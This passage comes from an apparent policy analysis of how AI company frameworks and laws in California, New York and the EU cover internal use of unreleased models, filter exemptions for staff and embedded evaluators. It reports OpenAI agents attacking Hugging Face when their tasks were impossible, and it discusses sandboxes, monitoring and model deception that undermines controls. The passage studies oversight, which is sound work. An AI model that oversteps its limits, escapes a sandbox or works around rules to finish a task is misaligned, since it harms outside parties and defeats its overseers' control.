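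After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI tightened its monitoring, its rules for pausing work and its limits on internet access. In August, it also had to consider the Critical level seriously when it moved its Astra model, still in development, to more secure environments.

These changes mostly restrict agents by making it harder for a model to leave its sandbox or act unobserved. They don't determine which researchers may use a model that answers questions about pathogens.

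### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail any task they can finish only by working around the rules. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face because their tasks were impossible would have violated the requirement to fail such tasks.

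Microsoft had not used the draft code in training when it was published, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code would only describe how a model should behave. Nadella also wants controls outside the model, because a company needs a way to stop a model that doesn't follow the code. The rules on shutdown and task failure would not stop Microsoft from giving its staff a version of the model that refuses fewer requests.

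### Evaluators inside the companies

Written policies are more useful if someone can compare them with the settings the company actually uses. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

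OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
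| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI may request a delay |

Redaction can matter a great deal even when a company has no veto. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about research speed from one METR assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers could tell that evidence was missing, though they couldn't judge it for themselves. A similar right would be valuable in a report on exemptions, where a company could fairly withhold the names of exempted staff but would have less reason to hide how many there were.

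The Responsible Scaling Policy gives outside reviewers of a Risk Report stronger rights on paper. Anthropic may remove only what the law or its legal rights require from the version they see, and has to ask them for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers also assess whether the redactions in the public version are fair. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. But they review a document that Anthropic wrote. An embedded evaluator with access to the system that controls the filters could look for an exemption that the document left out.

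These arrangements are voluntary, but Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company. According to passages Lifland quotes, the proposal would also require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland and his colleagues support these ideas. They expect disputes over what to block, because risk assessment is still crude, but they would rather the government decide than trust each company to judge its own work.

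### California, New York and the European Union

The main laws covering frontier AI treat unreleased models in different ways.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models not yet on the market | Large developers must address catastrophic risk from internal use | Largely follows California | Largely exempt while they stay internal |
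| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### California

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

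A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. An employee using an unfiltered model to develop a pathogen could fall under the first of these.

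But the law mostly lets companies choose their own safeguards. One could satisfy the requirement by writing that it manages internal risk through vetting and access controls rather than filters. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic keeps its response to SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce a promise as part of the framework if it appears only in the policy.

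The state can also act against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could break this rule by falsely telling the public that all its staff used filtered models, but might not if it had honestly failed to notice that some used unfiltered ones.

Under the reporting rules, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception can also count if it undermines the developer's controls, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it may not have met the first rule, and lawyers could argue about whether it met the second.

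The fine under SB 53 is small for a large AI company. Some OpenAI researchers were each spending $23,000 a day on agents, which adds up to $1 million in about six weeks. The law probably has more influence through publicity and its protections for employees who report serious dangers.

#### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The RAISE Act also sets up an office to oversee them. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duties on internal use during the incidents of summer 2026.

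#### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once a company places it on the European market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital (an explanatory passage that is not itself binding) adds that a company's purely internal use of its model shouldn't count as placing it on the market, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

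An internal research model could be hard to classify under that distinction. If it helps write the code and training data for a commercial chatbot, a regulator might call it essential to the product, while the company would probably call it an ordinary development tool. Whether a model such as Model 2 is covered could depend on which description is accepted.

Under EU law, providers of the most capable models on the market have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to assess risk throughout a model's life and protect its weights from insiders as well as outside attackers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. These rules give companies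 reasons to screen staff and limit access to weights, but don't require them to apply the misuse filters used for the public to employee accounts.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

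Both sides can cite OpenAI's own disclosures. The state can point to the warning signs that staff dismissed. OpenAI can answer that the test had to run without the misuse classifier, but that reason doesn't excuse the faulty sandbox or the lack of review for risky actions.

If California wins on this theory, companies will have a strong reason to record why each safeguard is off and what replaces it, even without a statute that lists the safeguards in advance. But courts judge such cases after harm has occurred, so they would be unlikely to review an exemption that never led to a visible incident.

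### Whether any rule forbids a general exemption

Suppose that a company decides to let all 2,000 of its researchers use its newest model with the weapons classifier off.

Meta's framework is the clearest obstacle. If the model were dangerous enough for Meta to withhold it, only a core research team could have access, and it would be hard to call 2,000 people a core team. It is less clear whether this limit would apply to a model that Meta had judged safe to release because of its filters, since staff would be using it without them.

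Anthropic's policy probably allows the exemption. The company could call its researchers trusted users and point to its access controls. It would have to keep to the safeguards in its last Risk Report or disclose any noteworthy change. It would also have to make a strong attempt to ensure that a lasting change didn't significantly raise the risk. Since November, its recommendation on malicious insiders has counted against a general exemption. The recommendation isn't binding, but an employee or evaluator could reasonably ask why Anthropic was ignoring it.

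OpenAI's April 2025 framework doesn't forbid lowering filters for internal research, because its misuse safeguards apply to outside release. The framework would be harder to comply with if the company also removed monitoring and sandboxes from agents that used a model rated High for capability on a large scale. Google DeepMind would have to review large-scale internal use of a model above a certain level of skill at AI research, but could approve that use even if the model had no weapons filter. The SpaceX and Microsoft frameworks set no comparable limit on use by staff.

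None of the three laws bans the exemption outright. California's comes closest, because it requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. A company could therefore make a credible promise by limiting exemptions in that framework, with a maximum number of people and an expiry date. Breaking the limit would then violate state law. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
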